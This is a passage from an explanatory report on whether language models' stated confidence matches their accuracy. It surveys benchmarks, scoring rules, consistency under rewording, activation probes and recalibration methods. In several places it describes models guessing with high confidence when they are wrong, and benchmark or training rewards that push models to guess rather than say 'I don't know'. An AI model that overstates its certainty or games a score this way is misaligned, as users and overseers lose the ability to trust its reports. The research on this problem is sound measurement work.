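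The second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases. Each of the 16 models tested now gives a confidence from 0 to 4 with its diagnosis, or answers "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

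Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to the radiologists', but it did not score the most points. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to hand to a person. Open-weight models and models made for medical use attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The research team says that several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often.

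Models that behave very differently can get the same total. If a fully confident answer gains ten points when right and loses ten when wrong, a model could score about 760 by getting 76 cases right and declining the other 124, or by answering all 200 and getting 138 right and 62 wrong. A hospital would presumably treat these two models very differently.

Nor does a high score necessarily mean good calibration. Suppose that lower confidence reduces the possible gain and the possible loss equally. If a model has a probability q of being right and stakes s points, its expected score is

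```
q × s − (1 − q) × s = s × (2q − 1)
```

This is positive whenever q is above one half, so a model that is 60% sure scores best on average by reporting full confidence. Below one half, it scores best by answering "I don't know". Under this rule, unlike the Brier score, a model never gains by honestly reporting intermediate confidence. RadLE 2.0 is therefore better evidence of whether models answer "I don't know" when they should than of whether their reported confidence is accurate.

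### Guessing instead of abstaining

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis that also measures abstention. The test's main score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for declining to answer. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

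The test's most quoted figure is its "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

```
wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)
```

This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Suppose one model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, gets 80 wrong and declines 20, and another gets 600 right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200. The first has a rate of 80% and the second a rate of 50%, although the second makes more than twice as many errors.

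The rate doesn't measure calibration either, because the test doesn't use a confidence number. A model that marked every guess as 10% likely to be right could be perfectly calibrated and still have a rate of 100%. A model that declined every question it couldn't answer would have a rate of zero, even if the confidence it reported for its other answers was badly calibrated.

In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Since the main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, it is possible to work out approximately how two of the leading models divided their answers:

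| Model | Main score | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude answered more questions correctly, but Gemini gave far fewer wrong answers. A user who can easily check an answer might prefer Claude, while software that acts on every answer would be safer with Gemini. Rankings by accuracy alone don't show this difference. For example, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy on this test, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

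The rates have changed quickly. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, at 53%, but had a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. These figures come from the first version of the test. The October 2026 version removed questions that had become too easy, so small differences between figures from the two versions mean little.

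#### Confidence without abstention

A model can report useful confidence but fail to use it when deciding whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA (science questions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining scores zero, then answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

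As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence and its calibration stayed about the same. This is correct, because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But the models should have declined to answer more often, and they didn't. A company may therefore do better to have its software apply a threshold to the stated confidence than to ask the model not to answer when unsure.

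However, a threshold for leaving questions blank is useful only if a model's confidence can fall below it. Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training has four options per question, and leaving a question blank improves the expected score only if the chance of being right is below one quarter. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tests open models on this exam and points out that the largest of four probabilities that add up to 1 can never be below one quarter. A model that followed its own probabilities would therefore never leave a question blank.

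The researchers instead sort a model's answers on seven other exams into ten groups by confidence. To estimate the probability that a new answer is right, they use the accuracy of the group its confidence falls into. This estimate can fall below a quarter, even though the model's own confidence can't.

### Do reasoning models report better confidence?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the life-expectancy test, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five models that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models, and 0.48 for the other six. The average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the others.

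The study's division into chat and reasoning models follows how companies market them, and it is loose. Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model but solved 96.5% of the law school puzzles, as many as o3. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 count as reasoning models but solved only 42% and 45%, not far above GPT-4o's 36%. The two Claude models may have answered without their extended reasoning mode.

Claude Sonnet 4, a supposed reasoning model, also had one of the worst results in the study. On HaluEval, a model is shown a question and an answer, is told that it gave the answer earlier, and states how likely the answer is to be right. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average of 95.7%, although only 52% of the answers were right. o3 gave an average of 53.8%. HaluEval was the only test in which the models weren't told to reason first.

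Studies that vary reasoning within one model give cleaner evidence. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. The score at low effort varied by about 0.016 between runs, so the improvement from low to standard is modest, and there is no sign of a further gain at high effort. Podolak and Verma found the larger gain described earlier by comparing almost no reasoning with a few hundred tokens of it.

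*Beyond Confidence* tests two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen, each in a reasoning and an instruction-following version. At the larger size, both versions were overconfident by about 17 points on standard tasks. On hard tasks, the reasoning version was overconfident by 34 points and the instruction-following version by 57. Part of this difference may reflect accuracy, since a model that solves more hard tasks has less room to be overconfident.

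However, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions. The two findings are compatible, because reasoning may help a model estimate its chances on a question that has an answer and also make it more likely to produce an answer when none exists.

### Round numbers and hedging words

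Stated confidence looks more precise than it is. In the life-expectancy test, Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the chat models' stated confidence levels were multiples of five, and four of the six models used only multiples of five. The share was 61.1% for the reasoning models and less than 1% for token probabilities.

A model that reports confidence only in multiples of 5% has 21 possible values, and it may use just a few of them. Its number then works much like a choice between phrases such as "probably" and "almost certainly". Many answers can share the same value, so a small change to a threshold can affect all of them at once. If 200 invoice totals have a confidence of 0.90, changing the rule for accepting them without review from "at least 0.90" to "above 0.90" sends all 200 to a person.

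Words can carry information that the number leaves out. In the comparison of 80 models described earlier, Tao and colleagues found that hedging words were better than stated numbers for ranking answers. But tests with a fixed format tend to discard such words. Michael and colleagues found 54 model replies along the lines of "maybe" or "I'm not sure" promising, but left them out because they had no rule for scoring them. A schema with an optional comment beside each confidence number would preserve such replies.

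### Tasks with many steps

In these tests, a model reports one confidence number for one short answer. An AI agent that handles an invoice might read the total, find the purchase order, compare the supplier's bank details and enter the payment. If it reports a confidence of 0.95 at the end, the number could refer to the last step or to the whole task.

If a task has ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the errors all fall in the same tasks, for example because a bad scan spoils every step, the figure could be as high as 95%. The confidence reported for each step isn't enough to tell which case applies, so someone has to check completed tasks.

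ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to long texts or conversations with several turns. The hard-easy effect gives a reason to expect worse calibration there. Each added step lowers the chance that the whole task is right, and a model whose confidence responds too little to difficulty will probably not lower its number enough. An agent that records a confidence at every step, as well as one for the whole task, at least makes it possible to find out where the number goes wrong.

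### Where the studies agree and why they differ

Across the studies, confidence falls too slowly as questions get harder, whether the questions concern logic puzzles or life expectancy. The most accurate model also does not always report the most useful confidence. In Confidence Bench and RadLE 2.0, a Gemini model was the most accurate, but a Claude model scored best once confidence counted, though its lead in Confidence Bench disappears when scores are rounded. In AA-Omniscience, Claude was ahead on accuracy and Gemini was ahead once wrong answers were penalized. Neither company's models are generally better at indicating when their answers may be wrong.

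Much of the disagreement about how overconfident models are comes from the choice of questions, and most of the rest comes from what each test scores. RadLE 2.0 and AA-Omniscience reward declining to answer, so a model can rise in their rankings by changing when it answers, even if its stated confidence matches its accuracy no better than before.

Scores also depend on how a benchmark treats missing answers. Confidence Bench counts refusals as random guesses. Most refusals were on questions about the exact words of books, which some models declined to reproduce for copyright reasons. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of all questions, so its score partly reflects its rules on copyright.

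Michael and colleagues instead kept only the questions that every model had answered in a readable form, which reduced the law school puzzles from 230 to 86. If the puzzles that models failed to finish were mainly the harder ones, the models would be more overconfident on the full set than on these 86.

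## Does the number change when only the wording of the question changes?

The tests so far compare confidence with the truth, so they need known answers. Another kind of test doesn't, because it only checks whether repeated measurements of confidence agree. If the system reports a confidence of 0.95 in the recorded total for the Lindqvist invoice today and 0.75 tomorrow, and neither the invoice nor the recorded total has changed, something else must have changed the confidence.

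A tester can repeat the reading in four ways:

- send the same request again
- reword the request
- change the response scale, or the place in the format where the model gives its confidence
- ask logically linked questions, such as how likely the total is to be right and how likely it is to be wrong

### The same request again

Psychologists call agreement between the answers to identical requests test-retest reliability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends checking it even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable next token. Rounding differences in the computation and unannounced model updates can still change the output.

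*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) sent each question twice, a few minutes apart, to Jev, a decision model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. Only 39% of the repeated probabilities were identical, but the average difference was just 0.012. A change of 0.01 after rewording a question therefore might not be caused by the new wording.

### A reworded request

Rewording usually has a larger effect. In Meyer and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, rewording changed the confidence by an average of 0.043 to 0.084 when the answer stayed the same. *Look It Up* (2025) reports a more reassuring result for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. On 100 questions, the scores from two wordings of the confidence request correlated at 0.84 to 0.88.

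The two results are compatible, because a uniform shift does not change a correlation. If a new wording lowered every score by 0.10, the correlation would be perfect, but every invoice total scored between 0.90 and 1.00 would fall below a threshold of 0.90. A company that uses thresholds should therefore count how many answers cross them when the wording changes.

A system that writes 0.95 beside every total passes both tests, even though that number is useless. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a test of sensitivity, which checks whether answers with different meanings get different confidence. For the Lindqvist invoice, 1250.00 and 1.25 should not get the same number. The researchers tested ten methods on 11 models and found that most gave steady numbers under rewording but distinguished poorly between different answers.

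Their simulation shows that ordinary scores can miss this fault. An estimator that uses each question's difficulty but ignores the answer gets an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. It gives two readings of the same invoice the same confidence, so it can't be used to choose between them, although it can separate clean invoices from stained ones.

### A different scale or place in the format

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on different numerical scales. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the three values each model gave most often made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 for 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those.

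The researchers measured how well confidence separated right from wrong answers with an efficiency ratio from signal detection theory, in which higher is better:

| Model | Scale 0–100 | Scale 0–20 | Scale 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The scale from 0 to 20 did best for every model. It has as many values as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100, so it may lose little detail that the models would have used. The size of the ratio is hard to interpret because the paper's formula calculates both the numerator and the denominator from confidence, while psychologists calculate one of them from the answers. But the part of the ratio that measures separation, taken alone, changes in the same direction as the ratio.

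The prompt defined 60 as no confidence on the scale from 60 to 100. A reply of 90 meant a confidence of (90 − 60) / 40, or 0.75, but the models kept answering near the top as if the scale had not changed. They also tended to give round numbers. GPT-5.2 gave a multiple of five in 77% of its replies on a scale from 0 to 73.

Confidence measurements can be almost uncorrelated when the question formats differ more. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five small Qwen2.5 models with three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between the formats were 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247. They were low partly because 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, so the numbers varied little.

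The models' decisions to pass are harder to explain. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering raised the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeded two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had reported at least 90% confidence. Larger models may be more consistent. *Beyond Confidence* found strong agreement between confidence expressed as a number and confidence expressed on a scale of ten phrases, especially for the Claude and GPT models it tested.

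It also matters whether a model states its confidence with its answer or in a second call. In Meyer and colleagues' test, DeepSeek Flash had a Brier score of 0.042 when it stated its confidence in the same record as the answer, but 0.132 when it did so in a second call. Its confidence in the second call averaged 78%, although 91% of the answers were right. Claude Sonnet 5's scores were much closer, at 0.049 and 0.061.

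### The chance of success and the chance of failure

Logically linked questions provide a stricter test, because the rules of probability fix how the answers must fit together. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 everyday scenarios, such as a person taking an exam. Each model estimated the chance of success and, in a separate request, the chance of failure, both from 0 to 100. The researchers then calculated a signed gap:

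```
gap = success − (100 − failure) = success + failure − 100
```

Suppose a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The startup will either succeed or fail, so the two answers should add up to 100%, and we can check this without knowing the outcome. The gap is 70 + 15 − 100, or −15, so the model has assigned 15 points to neither outcome. The chance of failure should be 30% if the first answer is right, and the chance of success should be 85% if the second is right, but the gap doesn't show which answer to correct.

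Cho and Koshiyama call a positive gap optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. 14 models leaned optimistic, with average gaps from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Only Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7, leaned pessimistic. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of +6.1.

The gap remained after most changes of wording. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism bias lowered its average estimate by 3.6 points, but the estimate was still optimistic. Across six languages, a model's gap typically varied by 1.5 points, compared with 7.2 points between models. The gap disappeared when the scenario stated the probability, for example an acceptance rate of 25%, so the models could copy a number consistently.

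The formula does not fully support the labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic", because it only adds the two answers. A 15% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure would also give −15, although that forecast is far gloomier. A positive gap can mean only that a model gives high numbers to whatever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4-mini, with a gap of +13.1, gave success about 57% and failure about 56% on average. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that this is inflation of both answers rather than optimism. Sonnet 4.6 gave success about 43% and failure about 49%, so its gap comes mainly from low estimates of success. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the models are inconsistent, but weaker evidence that they are optimistic or pessimistic.

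### Probability rules tested on a decision model

Li and colleagues applied more of these rules to Jev. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For 100 of the texts, the labels were that one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not, and whether one of the other two did. A tenth question asked the model to choose among all three.

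The table shows the average violation of each rule, with X, Y and Z as the labels. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, and read its token probabilities.

| Rule | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| "X" and "not X" add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| "X" and "Y or Z" add up to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| "X", "Y" and "Z" add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
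| "Y or Z" equals "Y" plus "Z" | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| "Not X" equals "Y or Z" | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| "Y" is no more likely than "not X" or "Y or Z" | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| "X" gets the same probability in a yes-or-no question and a choice | 0.091 | 0.131 |

Jev came closer to satisfying every rule, but its violation of the first was about five times what repeat noise would produce. Its probabilities were also too high on average. It gave single labels an average probability of 0.380, when one label in three applies, so its three separate answers added up to 1.14 on average. A company that asked separately whether a document was an invoice, a receipt or an order could not treat the three numbers as shares of 100%.

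The comparison with Qwen depends on how the researchers obtained its probabilities, because its violation of the first rule fell from 0.293 to 0.122 when the model wrote them out. Li and colleagues also did not separately test the effect of rewording a question without changing its meaning. Jev's answers to "not X" and "Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, differed by 0.060, so part of the 0.064 may reflect sensitivity to wording in general rather than trouble with negation.

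Asking one choice question makes the probabilities add up to 1, but also makes them depend on which options are listed. According to *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), every option added to Jev's list changed the odds between the correct option and its strongest rival by more than those odds varied when the same question was repeated. Separate yes-or-no questions avoided this but were about nine points less accurate. A probability from a choice question is therefore hard to interpret without the full list of options.

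### Option names and their definitions

A caller can give each of Jev's options a short name and a definition. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, tested which of the two the model follows. They used 1,200 yes-or-no questions, a quarter of them about whether an invoice matched the purchase order and the delivery. In the normal version, "yes" was defined to mean that the condition held, and "no" that it did not. The other version swapped these definitions and said so explicitly in the request. The correct answer followed the definition, so in the swapped version "no" was correct when the condition held.

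Jev chose a different definition on 32.5% of questions, and its AUC (also called AUROC) fell from 0.815 to 0.581. A model that relied on the definitions would have chosen the same definition and returned its new name. Every answer was still one of the permitted options, so a schema check would not have detected the change.

The controls show that swapping the definitions alone did not cause this. The same swap changed 2.1% of Jev's decisions when the names were "0" and "1", and 2.0% when they were random strings. When the researchers repeated an identical request, at most 1.33% changed. The effect was stronger in Laya, an open-weight decision model, whose AUC fell from 0.938 to 0.232. A model with an AUC below 0.5 ranks the cases in the wrong direction, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

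Few companies would define "yes" as "no", so the experiment is a stress test rather than an estimate of everyday errors. But a company could easily create a milder conflict by accident, for example by defining "approved" to include invoices that still need a signature. Sun and colleagues recommend neutral names, which did not reduce Jev's accuracy on these questions. However, on questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the original names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%, so a company should test new names before relying on them.

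### Stated confidence against token probability

Researchers who compare stated confidence with token probability make several choices that they often don't report. Of the choices Kim and Kang measured, the text before the answer, described earlier, mattered most. The figures below are the AUROC of stated confidence minus the AUROC of token probability, averaged over 20 combinations of model and question set.

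| Text before the answer | Difference |
|---|---|
| The question, with "Answer:" at the end of the user's message | +0.134 |
| The question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | +0.153 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | −0.019 |
| The prompt that originally asked for the answer and confidence | −0.055 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better in the first two cases and worse in the other two. Most of the change came from the instruction rather than from where the answer began. The main experiments used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion. The shift was much smaller when the models chose from listed options.

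The number also depends on which tokens are used. For the Lindqvist total, the first token alone gives 0.99, while the geometric mean calculated earlier is 0.87. In Kim and Kang's experiments, using the first token instead of the geometric mean changed the AUROC difference by 0.026 to 0.070 on average, depending on the text before the answer.

The token probability and the stated confidence must also refer to the same answer. Under the original prompt, the token probability of the reference answer is on average 0.458 lower than that of the model's own answer. Stated confidence also depends on which answer is supplied, but not always for good reasons. Replacing an accepted spelling of a correct answer with the standard spelling raised stated confidence by 0.114, while the correct answer received only 0.056 more than another model's plausible wrong answer. A system that checks a colleague's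 reading of an invoice therefore needs a separate test for that task, even if its confidence in its own readings is well calibrated.

### What to report with a confidence figure

Kim and Kang turn their findings into a reporting checklist. Together with the other experiments, it suggests that two confidence figures are comparable only if their reports give:

- the model and its version, the sampling settings and the date
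- the full prompts that produced the answer and the confidence, including the response scale and any option names, definitions and lists
- whose answer the model rated, and its exact wording
- for token probabilities, which tokens the software read, how it combined them and the complete text before them
- the questions, the rule for marking answers right, and how ECE was calculated, with a ranking measure such as AUROC beside it
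- the variation between identical requests, and the uncertainty of any difference between the two figures

If any measurement choice differs between two figures, the tester should measure both again under the same conditions. Rescaling one is not enough, because changing the prompt can alter how the answers rank as well as how high the numbers are. For the same reason, a company that rewrites its invoice prompt should recheck its review threshold before the software pays another bill.

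## Why is reported confidence often wrong, and can it be corrected?

The confidence a model reports changes with wording, but it is usually too high. One likely cause is that developers mostly score and train models on whether their answers are right, without rewarding honest confidence. Experiments on models' activations suggest that stated confidence follows a model's readiness to stand by an answer more closely than the chance that the answer is right, which may be another cause. Companies can correct the numbers afterwards, and developers can train models to report better ones, but the gains are often smaller on new kinds of question.

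### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a probability q of being right earns q points on average by guessing and zero by leaving the question blank, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero.

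A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing. Suppose two models each answer the first 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first model answers "I don't know" and scores 60 overall. The second guesses, gets four right and scores 64, even though it gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none. A developer who keeps the version with the highest score will keep the one that guesses. A company that tests models on reading invoices creates the same incentive if it scores an empty field no higher than a wrong one.

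The paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". It proposes that benchmarks state a confidence target, t, in their instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

```
q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)
```

This is positive only when q is above t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the target. For a target of 75% the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although the paper prints 2. The main score of AA-Omniscience corresponds to a target of 50%.

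The paper proposes adding these targets to established benchmarks, because a separate test of guessing has little influence while the main rankings still reward guessing. Testers could also use the targets to check a model that reports no confidence, by measuring whether it answers fewer questions, and more accurately, as the target rises.

The argument only partly explains overconfidence. It explains why a model answers when it should decline, but not why it writes 95% beside the answer, since that number doesn't affect the score on an exam that marks only answers. The survey of benchmarks shows how they award points but doesn't measure how much those points influence training. The paper also acknowledges that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" treats small and large errors alike.

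Models may also fail to follow a stated confidence target. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 27B to decline whenever its confidence was below a given threshold. It declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% above that. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and with 13 of them the model declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. A benchmark with confidence targets would therefore partly measure how well a model responds to one wording.

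### What training does to confidence

Pre-training tends to produce well-calibrated token probabilities because it minimises the logarithmic score, and a model whose probabilities were systematically too high could improve that score by lowering them. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. GPT-4's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before this stage, but much less closely afterwards. This early result covers token probabilities in one old model, not stated confidence.

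Developers of reasoning models often give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model reports. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

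Ma and colleagues argue that this reward pushes a model to put all its probability on a single solution. A mixture of several correct solutions earns the same reward, but nothing in the reward stops the probability from concentrating on one. The model can then assign equally high probability to a wrong answer to a new problem.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of training on Qwen2.5-7B, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Calibration improved on new HotpotQA questions, where ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. It worsened on six other question sets, where accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

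After training, the calibration error equaled the share of wrong answers in both cases (37% and 46%), which is the result a model gets if it reports 100% confidence in every answer. AUROC was 0.50, so the reported confidence no longer helped to find errors.

Other studies of reasoning models have reached different conclusions. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones, and that their calibration improved as their reasoning went on. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of slow reasoning.

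*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports the opposite for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On statements from the UN climate panel, the model's overconfidence grew from 6 to 21.3 points as its reasoning allowance rose from zero to 384 tokens. But the model had to predict how much confidence human experts had placed in each statement, which is a different task from judging its own answers.

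Some of the disagreement arises because training rewards and reasoning on a particular question can affect reported confidence differently. A reward for correctness alone does not encourage a model to report doubt, but reasoning may still reveal grounds for it. Damani and colleagues measured both effects on the six other question sets. When the model trained only for correctness analysed its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.39. A different model, trained with a reward for calibration, had an ECE of 0.26 without this analysis.

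### Accuracy information inside the model

A model's activations can contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) tested this on three families of open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, another asked only how likely it was to succeed, and a third asked for both.

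The researchers had the model solve each problem 50 times. They then trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with the model's actual accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

Each probe is a list of weights, one for each activation, so it defines a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the accuracy and confidence probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the model, so the two directions were almost at right angles.

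Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. The angle alone doesn't prove this, because two probes at right angles can still give correlated results if the activations they read tend to rise and fall together. The researchers therefore compared ten directions for each signal and found about as little overlap as between random sets of directions. The poor calibration of the stated numbers also supports their conclusion.

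When the prompt asked for both a solution and a confidence number, the activation directions for accuracy and confidence were opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. When it asked only for confidence, the similarity reached +0.26. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect", but the joint prompt asked for confidence first, and the activations were recorded before the model wrote any reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't test records that put the confidence field after the answer.

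### Commitment to an answer

Stated confidence may follow something other than accuracy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it, which meant showing it to an imaginary user, or replace it with "I don't know". The prompts for the answer and rating didn't mention this choice.

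Kumaran used the same confidence ratings to calculate two AUROC scores, one for how well they separated right answers from wrong ones and one for how well they separated answers the model committed to from those it withheld. Across eight models and four question sets, the second score was 0.16 higher on average. For token probabilities, the two scores were about the same.

A model could produce such a gap simply by withholding every answer it rates below 70. Its rating would then predict perfectly whether it answers, even if the rating were only a rough estimate of accuracy. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict and tested the remainder. In the four models that didn't reason first, the remainder still predicted whether the model committed to an answer (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (median AUROC 0.49).

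This result doesn't fully exclude the simple rule. If errors in the rating also affect the decision, the remainder would consist largely of those errors, so it would predict commitment but not correctness, as it did here. Under either explanation, part of the stated confidence is related to what the model will do but gives no information about whether it is right.

Kumaran also examined activations in Gemma 4 31B immediately after it had answered, before the prompt about committing. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probe directions were again almost at right angles.

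The comparison with token probability is less informative for the four reasoning models because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning. Stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons. It still predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set.

### Confidence that affects behaviour

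Kumaran and colleagues' *Causal Evidence* paper tests whether a model's internal confidence affects what the model does, so it does not contradict the finding that reported confidence is often wrong, though its title seems to. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to decline, and got 63.7% right. When the researchers added that option, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

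The token probability of GPT-4o's original answer predicted whether it would later decline to answer. In a statistical model with several predictors, this probability had about ten times the effect of question difficulty or the other predictors. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when this probability, after recalibration, was about 77%.

To test cause and effect, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it was answering. They added or subtracted the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. At the strongest low-confidence setting, the model declined 66.5% of questions and answered 59.2% of the rest correctly. At the strongest high-confidence setting, it declined 7.0% and answered 53.7% of the rest correctly.

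The findings are compatible because an internal signal can control behaviour without accurately measuring correctness, just as a driver with a faulty fuel gauge still stops for petrol when the gauge reads low. Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline, even though it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

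The researchers sorted questions into high-confidence and low-confidence groups by the difference between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining. Another possible interpretation, therefore, is that adding this direction changed the model's willingness to answer more than it changed its estimate of being right, which would fit Kumaran's later result.

A more recent experiment gives a reason not to expect too much from probes. *Not One Belief* (2026) registered two predictions about what happens after a user tries to persuade a model of something false. The first was that an internal accuracy probe would predict correctness better than the model's stated confidence, but the probe's advantage was only 0.06, with a margin of error that included zero. The second was that stated confidence would rise, but it fell by 0.17.

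### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The easiest way to correct reported confidence is to adjust it without changing the model. A company collects answers it has checked, fits a rule that converts reported confidence into the accuracy observed among those answers, and applies the rule to new answers.

Temperature scaling fits a single number, T. The software takes the raw scores z that the model gives to the possible answers, divides them by T and converts them to probabilities:

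```
pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)
```

A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 questions with known answers to find that a T of 4.1 minimised calibration error for GPT-4o. This T lowers an option's probability from 0.97 to 0.50 if three other options each start at 0.01. The resulting ECE was 0.046.

Isotonic regression works on any confidence number, including one that the model writes as text. It replaces each number with the accuracy observed at that level, but never lets a higher number correspond to a lower accuracy. Suppose a company has checked 200 invoice totals:

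| Reported confidence | Totals | Share right | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 50 | 66% | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 60% | 0.63 |
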